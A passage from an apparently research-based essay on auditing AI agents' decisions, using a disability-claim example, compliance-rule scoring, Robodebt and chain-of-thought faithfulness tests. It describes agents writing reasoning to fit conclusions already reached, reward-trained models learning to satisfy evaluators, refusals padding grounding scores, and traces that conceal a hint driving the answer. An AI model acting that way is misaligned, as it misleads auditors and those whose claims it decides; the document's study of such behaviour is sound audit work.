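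Elkoussy and Perez (2026), in *AgentLTL*, write such rules in temporal logic, a formal language for statements about what happens when. The operator G means "at every point" and F means "now or at some later point", so the rule

$$G(\text{search} \rightarrow F\,\text{cite})$$

requires a citation after every search. The language can also express "for every", which Chernov's original format could not. An agency could therefore write the rule that the agent must open every medical report in the file. But the software takes the list of reports from the log. If the agent never asked for the contents of the file, the list is empty, and a rule about every item on an empty list counts as satisfied. The agency would need another rule requiring the agent to ask.

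Each rule $i$ has a weight $w_i$, and the compliance score is the share of the total weight that belongs to unbroken rules:

$$C = 1 - \frac{\sum_{i\ \text{broken}} w_i}{\sum_{\text{all } i} w_i}$$

Suppose the agency writes five rules for the disability agent and applies them to the log in the alignment above.

| Rule | Weight | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Assess remaining capacity before considering past work | 4 | Broken |
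| Compare the impairment with the list before considering past work | 2 | Kept |
| Consider past work before other work | 2 | Kept |
| Open the medical file | 1 | Kept |
| Send exactly one notice | 1 | Kept |

The total weight is 10, so the score is $1 - 4/10 = 0.60$.

The same log scores 0.86 by alignment and 0.60 by weighted rules. In the alignment score, the missing assessment and the web search count equally, as two departures out of a possible 14. The weighted score leaves out the web search, because no rule mentions it, and drops by 0.4 for the missing assessment. If the agency had given the first rule a weight of 1, the weighted score would have been $1 - 1/7$, or 0.86. With a pass mark of 0.8, whether the agent passes would therefore depend on the weight given to that rule.

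The score also depends on how the agency divides its requirements into rules. In AgentLTL, a rule that one step must come before another is broken if either step is missing. Suppose the agency adds a rule, also with a weight of 4, that the agent must compare the impairment with the list before assessing remaining capacity. The single omission now breaks two rules, and the score drops to $1 - 8/14$, or 0.43.

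Elkoussy and Perez state that the formalism does not supply the weights. They chose the weights for their own tests and expect domain experts to write the rules in practice, but they do not discuss whose experts these should be. For a benefits agent, they would probably be the agency's own unless a regulator or court insisted otherwise, so the agency being audited would decide how much each of its possible failures counts.

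An auditor can do without weights by failing any run that breaks any rule, as *CXBench* (Yu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) does when testing customer-service agents. This avoids disputes over what the weights should be, but an agent that sends a duplicate notice then fails just as one that never considered what the claimant can do.

### Testing agents with AgentLTL

Elkoussy and Perez built twelve task templates to test how well current models follow procedures. The templates use eight simple arithmetic tools with uninformative names such as "tool_a". In one template, the agent must keep calling a tool and adding up the results until the total reaches a target. Others involve choosing between branches, processing every item in a list, or running one loop inside another. Each template has five levels of difficulty, and a correct run takes between 2 and 50 calls.

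A program carries out each task correctly and derives the rules from that run. The rules fall into six layers: the overall order of the calls (weight 4), the order of particular pairs (3), the number of calls (3), the choice of branch (2), inputs taken from the instructions (1.5) and exact inputs, including calculated ones (1). Because exact inputs have a low weight, an early arithmetic error that makes every later input wrong does not ruin the score.

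Seven models each did 360 runs in each of three settings. In the baseline setting, the software scored the finished run. Under "block-and-warn", it checked each call in advance and blocked any that broke a rule, but let the call through if the model immediately repeated it unchanged. Under "soft-block", it ended the run after three violations of the same rule. Both blocking settings can enforce only the rules that can be checked before the run ends.

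| Model | Baseline compliance | Block-and-warn | Soft-block | Overall order kept (baseline) | Correct answers (baseline) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-397B | 0.909 | 0.896 | 0.937 | 62.2% | 98.9% |
| Qwen3-Next-80B | 0.874 | 0.829 | 0.799 | 68.6% | 43.3% |
| Kimi-K2.6 | 0.831 | 0.891 | 0.724 | 45.0% | 82.8% |
| Gemma-4-31B | 0.789 | 0.961 | 0.877 | 29.2% | 50.8% |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 0.735 | 0.823 | 0.739 | 15.3% | 94.4% |
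| Gemma-4-26B | 0.617 | 0.717 | 0.623 | 11.1% | 32.5% |
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 0.596 | 0.867 | 0.530 | 11.9% | 55.6% |

Order was the weakest layer for every model. Most chose the right branch and made the right number of calls far more often than they made them in the right order.

Models that complied with the procedure were also not always the ones that answered correctly. DeepSeek-V4-Pro gave the right answer 94% of the time but kept the overall order in only 15% of checks, while Qwen3-Next-80B followed procedure better than most and got more than half its answers wrong. An auditor would rank these two models in opposite orders depending on whether the audit covered only outcomes or only procedure. Some of DeepSeek-V4-Pro's departures may have been harmless, though, because the rules come from a single correct run and an agent can sometimes do arithmetic steps in another order without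 changing the result.

Block-and-warn raised compliance for five of the seven models and slightly lowered it for the other two, bringing the average from 0.76 to 0.85. Soft-block left the average almost unchanged at 0.75 and made three models worse than no enforcement, because a model whose run has ended cannot recover from its mistakes. Elkoussy and Perez have no general explanation of when blocking helps.

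They also used the compliance score to train a small model, Qwen3-4B. Half of the reward came from compliance, a quarter from the correct answer and a quarter from closeness to the correct run. On 39 tasks built from patterns that the model had not met in training, accuracy rose from 7.7% to 46.2% and compliance from 0.63 to 0.80. Accuracy also rose by 38 points on tasks with unfamiliar tool names, so the model had not simply memorised the names. On the full benchmark, accuracy rose from 13% to 57%, and the model made 9 calls per task instead of 50. But it still solved none of the tasks in the template that combines nested loops with branching, and nobody has repeated the experiment with a larger model. An auditor should know whether the developer trained the agent on the rules used in the audit, because a high score would then provide less evidence about conduct that the rules do not cover.

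#### Checking where an answer came from

The rules so far concern the agent's actions. Elkoussy and Perez also tested a rule about its answer. This rule, called grounding, requires every name, file path and number in the answer to have appeared in a tool's output. They asked three models where to find particular functions and classes in 16 public software projects, and collected 1,917 runs.

Under the ordinary instructions, the largest model, Qwen3.5-397B, gave correct but ungrounded answers in 49.7% of runs and correct, grounded answers in none. When the instructions told the models to answer only from retrieved evidence or refuse, no model gave correct, grounded answers in more than 4.1% of runs. The models probably remembered the projects from training. Under the ordinary instructions, accuracy fell from 52% on the most popular projects to 24% on the least popular, although project size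 and complexity also vary with popularity.

If the notice to the warehouse worker said "can sit for six hours", a grounding rule would check that "six hours" appeared in a document the agent had opened. This would catch an invented figure, but it would miss the error if the agent had taken the figure from the sentence "cannot sit for six hours".

A refusal to answer contains nothing to check, so it always counts as grounded. Most of the additional grounded answers that the larger models gave under the strict instructions were refusals.

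As a cross-check, another language model read each run and judged whether the log supported the answer. It agreed with the rule on 77.6% of runs. But both gave mostly negative verdicts, so they would often have agreed by chance. Cohen's kappa, which measures agreement beyond chance on a scale where 1 is perfect, was only 0.09. Elkoussy and Perez infer that the judge treated grounding, as they define it, as necessary but not sufficient. Their figures do not fit this well. The rule passed 20.9% of answers and the judge passed 6.4%. With 77.6% agreement, only about 2.5% of answers can have passed both, so more than half of the answers the judge passed must have failed the rule.

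### Logs with gaps

AgentLTL treats the log as complete. If an event is missing from the log, AgentLTL counts a rule requiring that event as broken and a rule forbidding it as satisfied, even if the agent performed the action and the software failed to log it.

Garg, Jia and Datta (2011), in *A Logical Method for Policy Enforcement over Evolving Audit Logs*, avoid this by letting each elementary statement be true, false or unknown. They distinguish four reasons why a log may not settle a statement. The statement may be a matter of judgment, it may concern the future, the fact may be in another organisation's records, or the log may omit a relevant moment in the past. Nian and colleagues' test would return "undecidable" for a rule with a missing field, but Garg and colleagues' algorithm checks as much of the rule as it can and returns the rest:

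$$\text{reduce}(\mathcal{L}, \varphi) = \psi$$

Here $\mathcal{L}$ is the log, $\varphi$ is the rule and $\psi$ is the part still to be checked.

Their example is a privacy rule. When someone asks an organisation for their own records, an administrator in the records department must respond at the earliest feasible time, and within 30 days. The check goes as follows:

1. The log shows that Alice asked for her medical record on day 3, and has no answer yet. The algorithm returns a specific obligation, that someone in the records department must send Alice her medical record by day 33. It also returns the general rule, for any requests still to come.
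2. On day 11 Bob, who works in the records department, sends Alice a message. The algorithm runs again on the longer log and confirms Bob's role and the date.
3. It returns three questions for a person. Does the message really contain Alice's medical record? Was it infeasible to answer on day 3? Was it infeasible on day 7, the only other moment in the log before the reply? It also leaves open the possibility that another message before day 33 satisfies the rule.

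The same method works for the missing date on the disability notice. A first run on the agency's log would return the condition that the worker asked for reconsideration within 65 days (including the presumed delivery time) of the date on the notice. If the mailing contractor has that date, the auditor could then add the contractor's records and run the method again.

Garg and colleagues prove that each run finishes, that the remaining part is equivalent to the original rule on any later version of the log, and that it contains only statements whose truth can't be determined from the current log. They applied the method to HIPAA, the American health privacy law, which has 84 clauses about transmitting information. They estimate that software could settle every elementary statement in 17 of the clauses and at least 80% of the statements in another 24. In the other 43, a person would have to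 settle more than a fifth of the statements.

The guarantees assume the log is accurate. New information can change an entry from "unknown" to "true" or "false", but it cannot correct a wrong entry. The privacy rules also rely on senders to label what each message contains, and Garg and colleagues acknowledge that these labels may be inaccurate.

An auditor eventually has to stop waiting for more records. Garg and colleagues suggest that once the auditor has gathered everything relevant from all possible sources, they can treat any missing fact as false. If the log shows no approval, for example, the auditor would then assume that nobody gave one. This doesn't establish what happened, but it makes the organisation bear the consequences of keeping a poor log.

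### Claims and their evidence

An agent could take all seven steps in the right order and still write nonsense at each one. An auditor can examine the reasons themselves by setting them out as an argument graph, a diagram in which arrows connect each claim to its support. Engineers use similar diagrams to argue that critical equipment, such as aircraft systems, is safe.

Moghaddam (2026), in *Compliance-by-Construction Argument Graphs*, adapts them for decisions made with AI. The graph has separate types of node for claims, rules, evidence, assumptions, steps of inference and uncertainty. A language model drafts it from the case file, and ordinary software then applies five checks:

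- Every claim has at least one piece of evidence, or carries a label as an assumption that a person must approve.
- All the evidence comes from authorised sources.
- Every claim that the procedure requires is present.
- No claims directly contradict each other, unless the graph shows the conflict openly.
- Every node that a model wrote has a record of the model, the instructions, the sources it retrieved and any human edits.

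The warehouse worker's refusal would fail the third check because the graph has no claim about remaining capacity. The web search would cause a failure only if the agent used the results to support a claim and the agency had not authorised the web as a source. The comparison produces a list of faults, not a score, so nobody needs to choose weights.

Moghaddam's software checks that links are present, but it does not check whether the linked evidence supports the claim. In Vispute and Kadam's record of a database failure, the proof given that the network was working was a step that had only looked up addresses. That record would pass the first check because the claim points to some evidence, even though the evidence does not establish the claim.

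The survey *From Agent Traces to Trust* (2026) makes a related distinction between evidence that supports a conclusion and the steps that influenced it. The disability agent might cite a consultant's report that it opened only after deciding to refuse. The graph would look sound, and an auditor would notice the problem only by comparing the graph with the times in the action log.

Moghaddam designed the checks to run before a graph enters the official record. If a graph fails, the system explains the faults and has the model or a person repair it until it passes. An auditor could run the same checks later on a finished decision. But the published procedure saves only the version that passes, so an agency that used it would need to keep the failed drafts separately. Without them, an auditor could not tell whether a refusal was well supported from the start or the model found support only on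 its sixth attempt. Moghaddam gives worked examples but no measurements of how often the system catches a bad argument.

### Other reasoners on the same case

When a question has no agreed sequence, rule or list of necessary claims, an auditor can still ask other reasoners to decide the case and see where they diverge from the agent. *Auditing Multi-Agent LLM Reasoning Trees Outperforms Majority Vote and LLM-as-Judge* (Yang, Li and colleagues, 2026) describes a way to find those points of divergence. Its system, AgentAuditor, chooses between several agents' answers to the same problem.

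The system cuts each agent's reasoning into short steps and merges steps that mean nearly the same thing, producing a tree that starts with the reasoning the agents share and branches wherever they disagree. At each branching, called a "critical divergence point", the system assembles a packet with the shared steps that led there, the next few steps on each branch and the agents that took each branch. A language model then chooses a branch by judging each one's factual accuracy, logic, compliance with the terms of the problem, assumptions and lack of unnecessary steps.

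Suppose an auditor has four other agents decide the warehouse worker's claim, and combines their reasoning with the original agent's. All five might agree until they assess what the worker can still do. Three might then rely on a consultant's report that the worker can sit all day, while the other two point out that the report predates a scan showing further damage. The auditor would then know to read the report and the scan.

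Yang and colleagues tested AgentAuditor mainly on mathematics and general knowledge, with four existing methods for making agents work together. On average, it scored 3.2 percentage points higher than a majority vote. A language model that read all the agents' reasoning did no better than the vote overall and used nearly twice as much text as AgentAuditor. This suggests that a model compares reasoning better when it focuses on the point where agents disagree than when it has to judge all of their reasoning.

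The gains were largest where a minority of the agents was right and most were wrong, which a majority vote always gets wrong. In these cases, AgentAuditor found the right answer to 65% of school mathematics problems, compared with 7% for the model that read everything. The gap was much smaller on competition problems, at 82% against 73%. Where the majority was right, AgentAuditor wrongly overruled it in about 3% of the school problems and 8% of the competition problems.

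Yang and colleagues acknowledge that the method is of little use if all the agents follow the same wrong reasoning. This is a serious limitation for an audit, because the easiest way to get second opinions is to run more copies of the audited agent, which may repeat its mistakes. Using different models or human examiners would help.

The method is also harder to apply to benefit claims than one would expect from the scores. Yang and colleagues trained the judging model on problems with known answers so that it would not just side with the majority. Many disability claims have no known answer, only a later ruling by another official.

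### Where someone has to judge

Once someone has divided an agent's work into separate, labelled steps, software can count the steps, compare dates, check permissions and find missing links without human judgment. But dividing prose into steps itself requires judgment. If the agent's reasoning trace contains the sentence "the claimant could probably manage a desk job", someone has to decide whether that counts as an assessment of remaining capacity. If it does, the alignment cost is 1 instead of 2. AgentLTL avoids this question by checking only tool calls, so it would report the assessment as missing unless the agent had used a tool for it. AgentAuditor uses a similarity threshold, which could merge two steps that differ only by an important "not".

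Yu and colleagues divide the checking between software and a language model. Their CXBench contains 53 "rule cards" and 120 tasks in banking, telecommunications, insurance, health care, utilities and government benefits. Each card links a legal requirement to the evidence that would show compliance. One card concerns a customer who disputes a bank payment by phone. If the bank requires written confirmation, American rules require it to tell the customer and give the address. Software checks the order of events, the agent's permissions and whether the submitted details match those the customer confirmed. The language model judges matters of meaning, such as whether the agent made a misleading promise.

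Across seven models and 840 runs, 69% of runs reached the right outcome, but only 14% also passed the process check. Four-fifths of the successful runs therefore had at least one fault in the agent's process. The standard is strict, since one failed requirement of any severity fails the run. Software engineers reviewed the rule cards, and Yu and colleagues say that a failure in the benchmark is not a finding that anyone broke the law.

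Using a model as the judge makes the result less stable. *MANTRA* cites this variability as a reason to prefer fixed checks. Elkoussy and Perez had a model judge each run five times and averaged the verdicts, which reduces random variation but not a consistent bias.

A person can instead make the judgments first, and software can then apply the rules to them. *Lawful and Accountable Personal Data Processing with GDPR-based Access and Usage Control* (van Binsbergen, Steketee and colleagues, 2025) describes a system that does this for European data protection law, which has many terms that no program can interpret, such as "incompatible" purposes. A privacy expert decides how these terms apply to the case and enters the answers, and the software works out whether the processing is lawful. The system stores each answer and cancels it after a time, so an expert has to reconsider it.

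In a disability claim, "severe" and "can adjust to other work" are terms of this kind. If an official had entered those findings, an auditor could rerun the rules on them and would know whom to ask about each one. The auditor could also rerun the rules on findings the agent had entered, but would still have to read the medical file to find out whether they were reasonable.

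## What does a match or a departure show?

An auditor who does read the warehouse worker's medical file may find that the agent followed every step and still refused a claim it should have allowed, or that it skipped a step and still reached the right result. A determination is right if the law requires it on the true facts. There are four combinations of whether the agent followed every step and whether its determination was right. In each of these examples, the agent refuses the claim at step five.

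| | Right determination | Wrong determination |
|---|---|---|
| Match | The agent takes every step and finds, from a consultant's report, that the worker can do desk work. The worker can. | The agent takes every step and makes the same finding from the same report. A newer scan, which nobody requested, would show that the worker cannot sit for more than an hour. |
| Departure | The agent never assesses remaining capacity. The worker can do desk work anyway. | The agent never assesses remaining capacity. The worker cannot sit for more than an hour. |

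The two records in each row could be identical, word for word. The auditor can tell from the comparison which row a case belongs in, but usually needs facts from outside the record to find the column.

The harmless omission in the bottom row is still a fault because it leaves the agent without the evidence that the refusal notice must include.

### A correct calculation of an unlawful debt

Australia's Robodebt scheme produced matching records and wrong determinations on a very large scale. It was a government programme to recover overpaid benefits, and it ran from 2015 to 2019 on fixed rules, without a language model. A royal commission, a type of public inquiry, reported on it in July 2023. According to the commission's overview chapter, as it appears in the Tasmanian Times' *Report of the Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme* (2023), the scheme worked like this:

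1. The Department of Human Services obtained from the tax office the income that employers had reported for a benefit recipient, often as one figure for a whole year.
2. Software compared that figure with the income the recipient had declared. If they differed, the department told the recipient to go online and explain.
3. If the recipient did not reply, could not explain the difference or simply agreed with the employer's figure, the software divided that figure evenly among the fortnights in the period.
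4. If the average for a fortnight was more than the recipient could earn without losing benefit, the department raised a debt.

The Social Security Act bases entitlement on what a person earned in each fortnight. If someone earned A$13,000 in the first half of a year and nothing in the second, averaging would assign them A$500 in every fortnight. The software would then flag undeclared income in the second half of the year, when that person had no work and had truthfully reported no income.

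"Mr S", a casual security guard, said he had claimed benefits only in periods when he wasn't working. In 2016 the department asked him to check his income for 2011–12, and he confirmed the tax office's figure because it was correct for the year. The software averaged it and produced a debt of A$3,777.43, which the department cut to zero after he supplied more detail.

Robodebt also had ordinary software faults, but the averaging in Mr S's case was not one of them. An auditor who aligned his case with the four steps above would have found an alignment cost of 0 and a fitness of 1.

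Australia's acting Ombudsman, Richard Glenn, made a comparison of this kind in the audit *Centrelink's automated debt raising and recovery system* (2017). He examined the business rules behind the calculations and found that they "accurately capture the legislative and policy requirements". A few paragraphs later, the report explains that entitlement depends on income in each fortnight and that the tax office's annual figures lack the detail to assess it. It also quotes the department's own guidelines, which warned that averaging might give a wrong result and allowed it only after officers had tried every other way to find the actual income.

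Glenn found serious faults in the letters, the website and the demand that people produce payslips from years earlier. He also asked whether the department had estimated how often it overcharged people, learned that it had not, and suggested testing a large sample of debts. But his report did not question whether the law allowed averaging, and ministers afterwards cited it as proof that the scheme was lawful.

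In 2014, lawyers at the Department of Social Services advised that averaging might not be consistent with the legislation. When the Ombudsman's office asked for that advice, officials supplied it but falsely said that the scheme had since changed to meet the lawyers' concerns. The National Anti-Corruption Commission's *Operation Myrtleford* (2026) found that one official had engaged in serious corrupt conduct by intentionally misleading the Ombudsman.

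Members of the Administrative Appeals Tribunal compared individual debts with the Act. They set some aside because average earnings alone could not prove what a person had earned in a particular fortnight. These debts therefore matched the department's rules but departed from the law. The department corrected the cases it lost but kept using averages in others.

It stopped in November 2019, after the Solicitor-General had advised that averages alone could not establish a debt. The Federal Court declared the same that month. The government later refunded A$746 million to about 381,000 people and wrote off debts of A$1.751 billion. In June 2026 the court approved another A$475 million in compensation, according to Services Australia's *New robodebt class action settlement*. About 125,000 registered claimants will share it, Garbutt-Young reports in *Australia's biggest class action settlement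 approved*. Payments that need an individual assessment should start in mid-2028, nearly twelve years after the full online launch.

The Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme (2023) recommended that agencies make their business rules and algorithms available to independent experts. This would let outsiders compare the reference structure with the law, the comparison that Robodebt failed. The commission also recommended a body to audit automated decisions for their technical aspects, fairness, bias and usability. That list does not mention lawfulness, although an auditor could perhaps treat it as part of fairness. The Australian Government has accepted all the recommendations, some only in principle.

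### False inputs and missing evidence

A lawful rule can also produce a wrong determination if its inputs are false. "Ms H", another of Glenn's cases, left her employer in November 2010, moved away and claimed benefits. The tax office's data showed her working there for the whole financial year. The software spread her earnings over twelve months and produced a debt of A$5,874.53, which later fell to zero. Ms H said that when she first claimed benefits, she told the agency the job had ended.

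Even the department's old practice of averaging as a last resort would have produced a wrong result with those dates. The record would not have looked odd to an auditor, because it would have contained a figure from an official source, a correct division and a notice. Glenn explains how easily such dates arise, since an employer may report a student who works for two weeks in each holiday as employed from the first day to the last.

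*From Inference Routing to Agent Orchestration* (Chen, Liu and colleagues, 2026) describes the same limit in a much more modern system. The system has a language for writing policies that control what an AI agent may do, such as which tools it may call. A compiler produces both the decision logic and the format of the audit record from one source file, so the record cannot describe a different set of rules from the one that ran. This is a stronger guarantee than most audit records offer. But the rules act on scores from other software, such as a detector for "jailbreaks", which are attempts to talk a model out of its restrictions. If the detector gives a real jailbreak a score of 0.05, the agent lets it through and the record shows no problem. The paper states that its audit validates the decision, not the accuracy of the scores.

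In the disability example, the detector might be a program that reads scanned medical forms. If it misreads "cannot sit for six hours" as "can sit for six hours", the decision can still be wrong even if every later step is correct.

Missing evidence is even harder to notice. Before Robodebt, when a recipient could not explain a discrepancy, an officer would require the employer to supply detailed pay records. Robodebt dropped that step and left recipients to find the evidence themselves. Comparing a decision with Robodebt's design could not reveal the missing enquiry, because the design did not require one. Similarly, a comparison would not reveal that the disability agent never requests a new scan if its reference structure only requires it to consider what is already in the file.

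### Departures that may be proper

The reference structure is usually narrower than the law. An agency can add the lawful exceptions to its list of steps, but applying phrases such as "severe impairment" still requires judgement.

The pricing contract that Aler Tubella and colleagues wrote for Lufthansa limits fares to 30% above the average. That limit is only one acceptable reading of a vaguer standard, so a fare 31% above the average would depart from the contract but might still be lawful.

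They also suggest getting the regulator to approve the contract, so that a company can answer complaints by showing it complied. This would give companies some certainty and is reasonable where the rules are clear, which is where Aler Tubella and colleagues expect their method to work best. But if the approved contract is mistaken, companies will be able to use it to defeat valid complaints, much as ministers used the Ombudsman's report on Robodebt.

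#### When the reference is an expert

An auditor might instead compare the agent's reasoning with an expert's. The result then depends on which expert the auditor chooses, and for disability claims that choice can matter a great deal.

In *An instrument for quality assurance in work capacity evaluation* (Strahl, Gerlich and colleagues, 2019), 19 physicians reviewed the same 20 medical reports on people claiming German disability pensions. The physicians were experienced in this work, attended two days of training and used a shared manual with worked definitions. They judged overall whether each report's argument held together, had gaps the reviewer could bridge, or had gaps nobody could bridge.

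Agreement on that question ranged from 29.2% to 87.5%. Kendall's W, which runs from 0 (no agreement among reviewers' rankings) to 1 (identical rankings), was 0.39. Strahl and colleagues concluded that the overall judgement was not reliable enough, though it was no less reliable than in comparable studies.

The results for individual questions are more worrying for an auditor. Reviewers agreed most on whether the report used the standard form (W almost 0.9) and least on how well it evaluated the claimant's work-related limitations (W = 0.09). W can be low when most reports are of similar quality, but simple agreement on the question about limitations was also only 53%, compared with 83% on the question about the form.

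Experts also disagree about the claimants themselves. Kunz, Giezendanner and colleagues (2026), in *The reproducibility of structured functional assessments in a social security setting*, analysed 280 ratings of 55 people who had claimed Swiss disability benefits for mental disorders. One psychiatrist interviewed each claimant, and three others watched the video. All of them independently rated the claimant's limitations and estimated how much work the person could still do, from 0% to 100%. The measure of reliability was the intraclass correlation:

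$$\text{ICC} = \frac{\sigma^2_{\text{claimants}}}{\sigma^2_{\text{claimants}} + \sigma^2_{\text{psychiatrists}} + \sigma^2_{\text{residual}}}$$

Differences between claimants accounted for 46% of the variation in ratings of mental functions, but only 26% for ratings of the ability to do suitable alternative work. The rest came from differences between psychiatrists and unexplained variation. For the final estimate of work capacity, the two studies that supplied the data had found that differences between claimants accounted for 43% and 44%.

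Agreement on the limitations did not determine the conclusion either. Among claimants with the same overall limitation score, estimates of remaining capacity ranged from 5% to 100%. So even when the agent's assessment of limitations exactly matches an expert's, an auditor may have little idea what conclusion the expert would have drawn.

Some of this disagreement is not legitimate discretion. Kunz and colleagues think that insufficient training explains most of it. *Functional Interviewing Was Associated With Improved Agreement Among Expert Psychiatrists* gives some support to the idea that better procedure reduces disagreement. When interviews covered the required topics about work more fully, the standard error of the estimates was 20.6 percentage points, against 28.1 for the others.

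But a standard error of 20.6 is still very large. Kunz and colleagues calculate that for two experts to differ by no more than 25 points, the standard error must be below 9. By the same formula, a standard error of 20.6 allows differences of up to about 57 points (1.96 × √2 × 20.6). Some of these experts were presumably wrong, but an auditor who has only one expert's opinion can't tell whether that expert was. For a claim like this, a departure from one expert's reasoning is therefore weak evidence of error.

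### Agents that know the reference

If the agency copies the auditor's checklist into the agent's instructions, the agent must write a capacity assessment and cite a document for it, and soon every record will contain both. Some of those assessments will have shaped the result, but the agent may have written others to fit a refusal it had already settled on.

The value of a match depends on how much more often right determinations match than wrong ones. If 90% of right determinations and 50% of wrong ones match, a match multiplies the odds that a determination is right by 0.9/0.5, or 1.8. If the new instructions raise both figures to 99%, compliance scores rise, but the multiplier falls to 1 and a match no longer helps the auditor distinguish right determinations from wrong ones.

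Training can have the same effect. Chang and Chang warn that a model trained on rewards may learn to satisfy the evaluator instead of repairing its reasoning. They also say scores under their own record format measure compliance with a declared policy, and that there is no objective scale of reasoning quality.

An agency can still sensibly give its agent the rules and train it to follow them. When Elkoussy and Perez trained a small model partly on compliance, its accuracy also rose, although correct answers earned part of the reward. The agency then needs other evidence for the audit, such as rules that the developers did not use in training or facts that the agent cannot write itself. For example, an auditor could ask the hospital whether a newer scan exists.

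People also fit records to the references they will be checked against. In early 2015, the officials behind Robodebt were told that income averaging would need new legislation. The proposal that went to Cabinet said that no legislation was necessary, did not mention averaging, and stated that the way income was assessed would not change. It therefore showed ministers no legal problem to discuss. The National Anti-Corruption Commission found that another official had engaged in serious corrupt conduct by intentionally misleading Department of Social Services staff while they were preparing the submission.

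### Departures as a way to choose cases

An auditor can use a departure to decide which file to open first, without treating it as proof of anything. This more modest use is often a good one.

Let $e$ be the share of determinations that are wrong, $d_w$ the share of wrong determinations with a departure, and $d_r$ the share of right determinations with a departure. The chance that a determination with a departure is wrong is

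$$P(\text{wrong} \mid \text{departure}) = \frac{e\,d_w}{e\,d_w + (1-e)\,d_r}$$

This is higher than $e$ only if $d_w$ is greater than $d_r$. Suppose 100 of 1,000 refusals are wrong, and departures occur in 60% of the wrong ones and 20% of the right ones. The auditor would open 240 files and find 60 errors, or one in four, compared with one in ten for files chosen at random. The other 40 errors would be among the 760 refusals with no departure, so the auditor would also need to open some of those.

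A very strict reference makes the selection much less useful. In the customer-service tests by Yu and colleagues, 31% of runs reached the wrong outcome, and another 55% reached the right one with a fault in the process. Even if every wrong run also had a process fault, only 36% of the runs with such faults would have been wrong, barely more than the 31% expected from picking runs at random. Giving more weight to rules whose breach tends to change the result might help.

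If the reference is wrong, auditors who select cases by their departure from it can end up reviewing the wrong ones. A Robodebt officer who insisted on seeing payslips before raising a debt would have departed from the design and been more likely to get the amount right. An auditor who looked only at departures would have opened that officer's files and missed the debts calculated from averaged income.

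The reviewer must also do more than repeat the comparison, as officers did in Australia before Robodebt. Matching tax and benefit data produced roughly 300,000 discrepancies a year, and the department investigated the riskiest, about 20,000. Officers checked the file, spoke to the recipient and, if needed, obtained pay records from the employer. The royal commission thought these reviews had probably already found most of the overpaid money for the years in question.

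Between 17% and 26% of the discrepancies that officers took up with recipients in the three years from 2007 led to no debt. Glenn objected to calling a similar figure under Robodebt an "error rate", because these recipients had been sent a request for an explanation, not a bill. That objection is fair when a discrepancy only starts an enquiry. But under Robodebt, if the recipient didn't answer, the software could turn the discrepancy into a debt without an officer opening the file. By late January 2017, 76% of the people who had gone through the online system, 99,404 in all, had debts based on averaging.

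## Does the recorded reasoning show what drove the decision?

An investigator who could read Robodebt's rules could work out why the software had raised any particular debt. A language model has no such readable rules. It calculates its answers using billions of numbers, and the reasoning trace is the closest thing in the audit record to an explanation of those calculations. If the trace for the warehouse worker's claim reads "the consultant's report supports desk work, so the claim fails at step five", an auditor can check that the report exists and supports desk work, but it is much harder to find out whether the report is why the agent refused the claim.

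The checks described so far do little to show whether the recorded reasoning drove the decision. In the AER format, the model itself supplies the purpose and conclusion at each step, so those fields may not reflect what drove the decision either. A grounding check can trace a figure to a document, but it does not establish that the figure affected the result.

Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Chain-of-Thought Is Not Explainability*, set four conditions for a faithful trace ("chain of thought", or CoT, is the usual research term for such reasoning):

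- **Relevance.** The steps matter to the conclusion. If someone could replace a step with its opposite and still get the same answer, the step is irrelevant.
- **Dependence.** The conclusion rests on the stated reasoning and not on an undisclosed factor.
- **Completeness.** The trace includes every critical factor, though not every internal calculation.
- **Soundness.** The reasoning meets the relevant standards, such as logic or law.

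Soundness fits less well than the others, as Barez and colleagues partly concede, because a model can faithfully report bad reasoning.

### The hint experiment

Researchers can rarely observe what drove an answer, so they usually plant an influence themselves and look for it in the trace. The standard experiment has four steps:

1. Ask a model a multiple-choice question and record its answer.
2. Ask the same question with a hint that points to a wrong option, for example that a professor believes the answer is C.
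3. If the answer changes to C, conclude that the hint changed it.
4. Check whether the trace from the run with the hint acknowledges the hint.

$$\text{faithfulness rate} = \frac{\text{answers changed by a hint that the trace acknowledges}}{\text{all answers changed by a hint}}$$

Questions on which the hint had no effect drop out, so a model that rarely follows hints can still have a low rate.

Turpin and colleagues ran an early version of this test in 2023, in *Language Models Don't Always Say What They Think*. They arranged the example questions in the prompt so that the correct answer always had the same letter. According to Barez and colleagues, GPT-3.5 and Claude 1.0 then often chose that letter on new questions where it was wrong, and accuracy fell by as much as 36%. The written explanations never mentioned the pattern and instead gave arguments for whichever option the model had picked.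 An online essay, *the case for CoT unfaithfulness is overstated*, explains that the test compares cases with different biases but roughly the same written reasoning. If the answer depended only on that reasoning, changing the bias would not change the answer.

In 2025 Yanda Chen, Joe Benton and colleagues at Anthropic applied the test to models trained to reason at length before answering. The reasoning mentioned the hint in about 25% of cases for Claude 3.7 Sonnet and about 39% for DeepSeek-R1.

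Those figures cover two models that developers have since replaced. *Lie to Me* (Young, 2026) tested 12 open-weight reasoning models, which anyone can download and run, with 498 questions in 41,832 runs. In 10,276 cases, the model switched to the wrong option named in a hint. Another model, Claude Sonnet 4, read the traces from those cases and judged that 69.7% acknowledged the hint. The rate ranged from 39.7% for ByteDance's Seed-1.6-Flash to 89.9% for DeepSeek-V3.2-Speciale, and model size explained very little of the difference.

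When Young classified the same cases by a different method, the overall rate rose to 82.6%. This method first searched for keywords such as "professor" and counted any match as an acknowledgement. A panel of three models classified only the remaining traces. Claude Sonnet 4, by contrast, judged in every case whether the reasoning depended on the hint.

| Hint | What the model read | Rate by Claude Sonnet 4 | Rate by word search and panel |
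|---|---|---|---|
| Consistency | It chose this option in an earlier conversation | 35.5% | 68.6% |
| Sycophancy | A Stanford professor believes this option is right | 53.9% | 97.3% |
| Metadata | Tags on the question give this option as the answer | 69.9% | 60.4% |
| Grader | The automatic grading system expects this option | 77.7% | 80.6% |
| Unethical | Someone got this answer through unauthorised access | 79.4% | 88.4% |

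Much of the disagreement is therefore about what counts as acknowledging an influence. If a model mentions the professor's opinion and then argues for C on other grounds, the word search counts that as an acknowledgment, but Claude Sonnet 4 may not. A bare mention still gives an auditor a useful lead, but only an admission of reliance explains the decision. The choice of method also changes which models look trustworthy. Qwen3.5-27B ranked first of the 12 by word search and panel, but seventh by Claude Sonnet 4.

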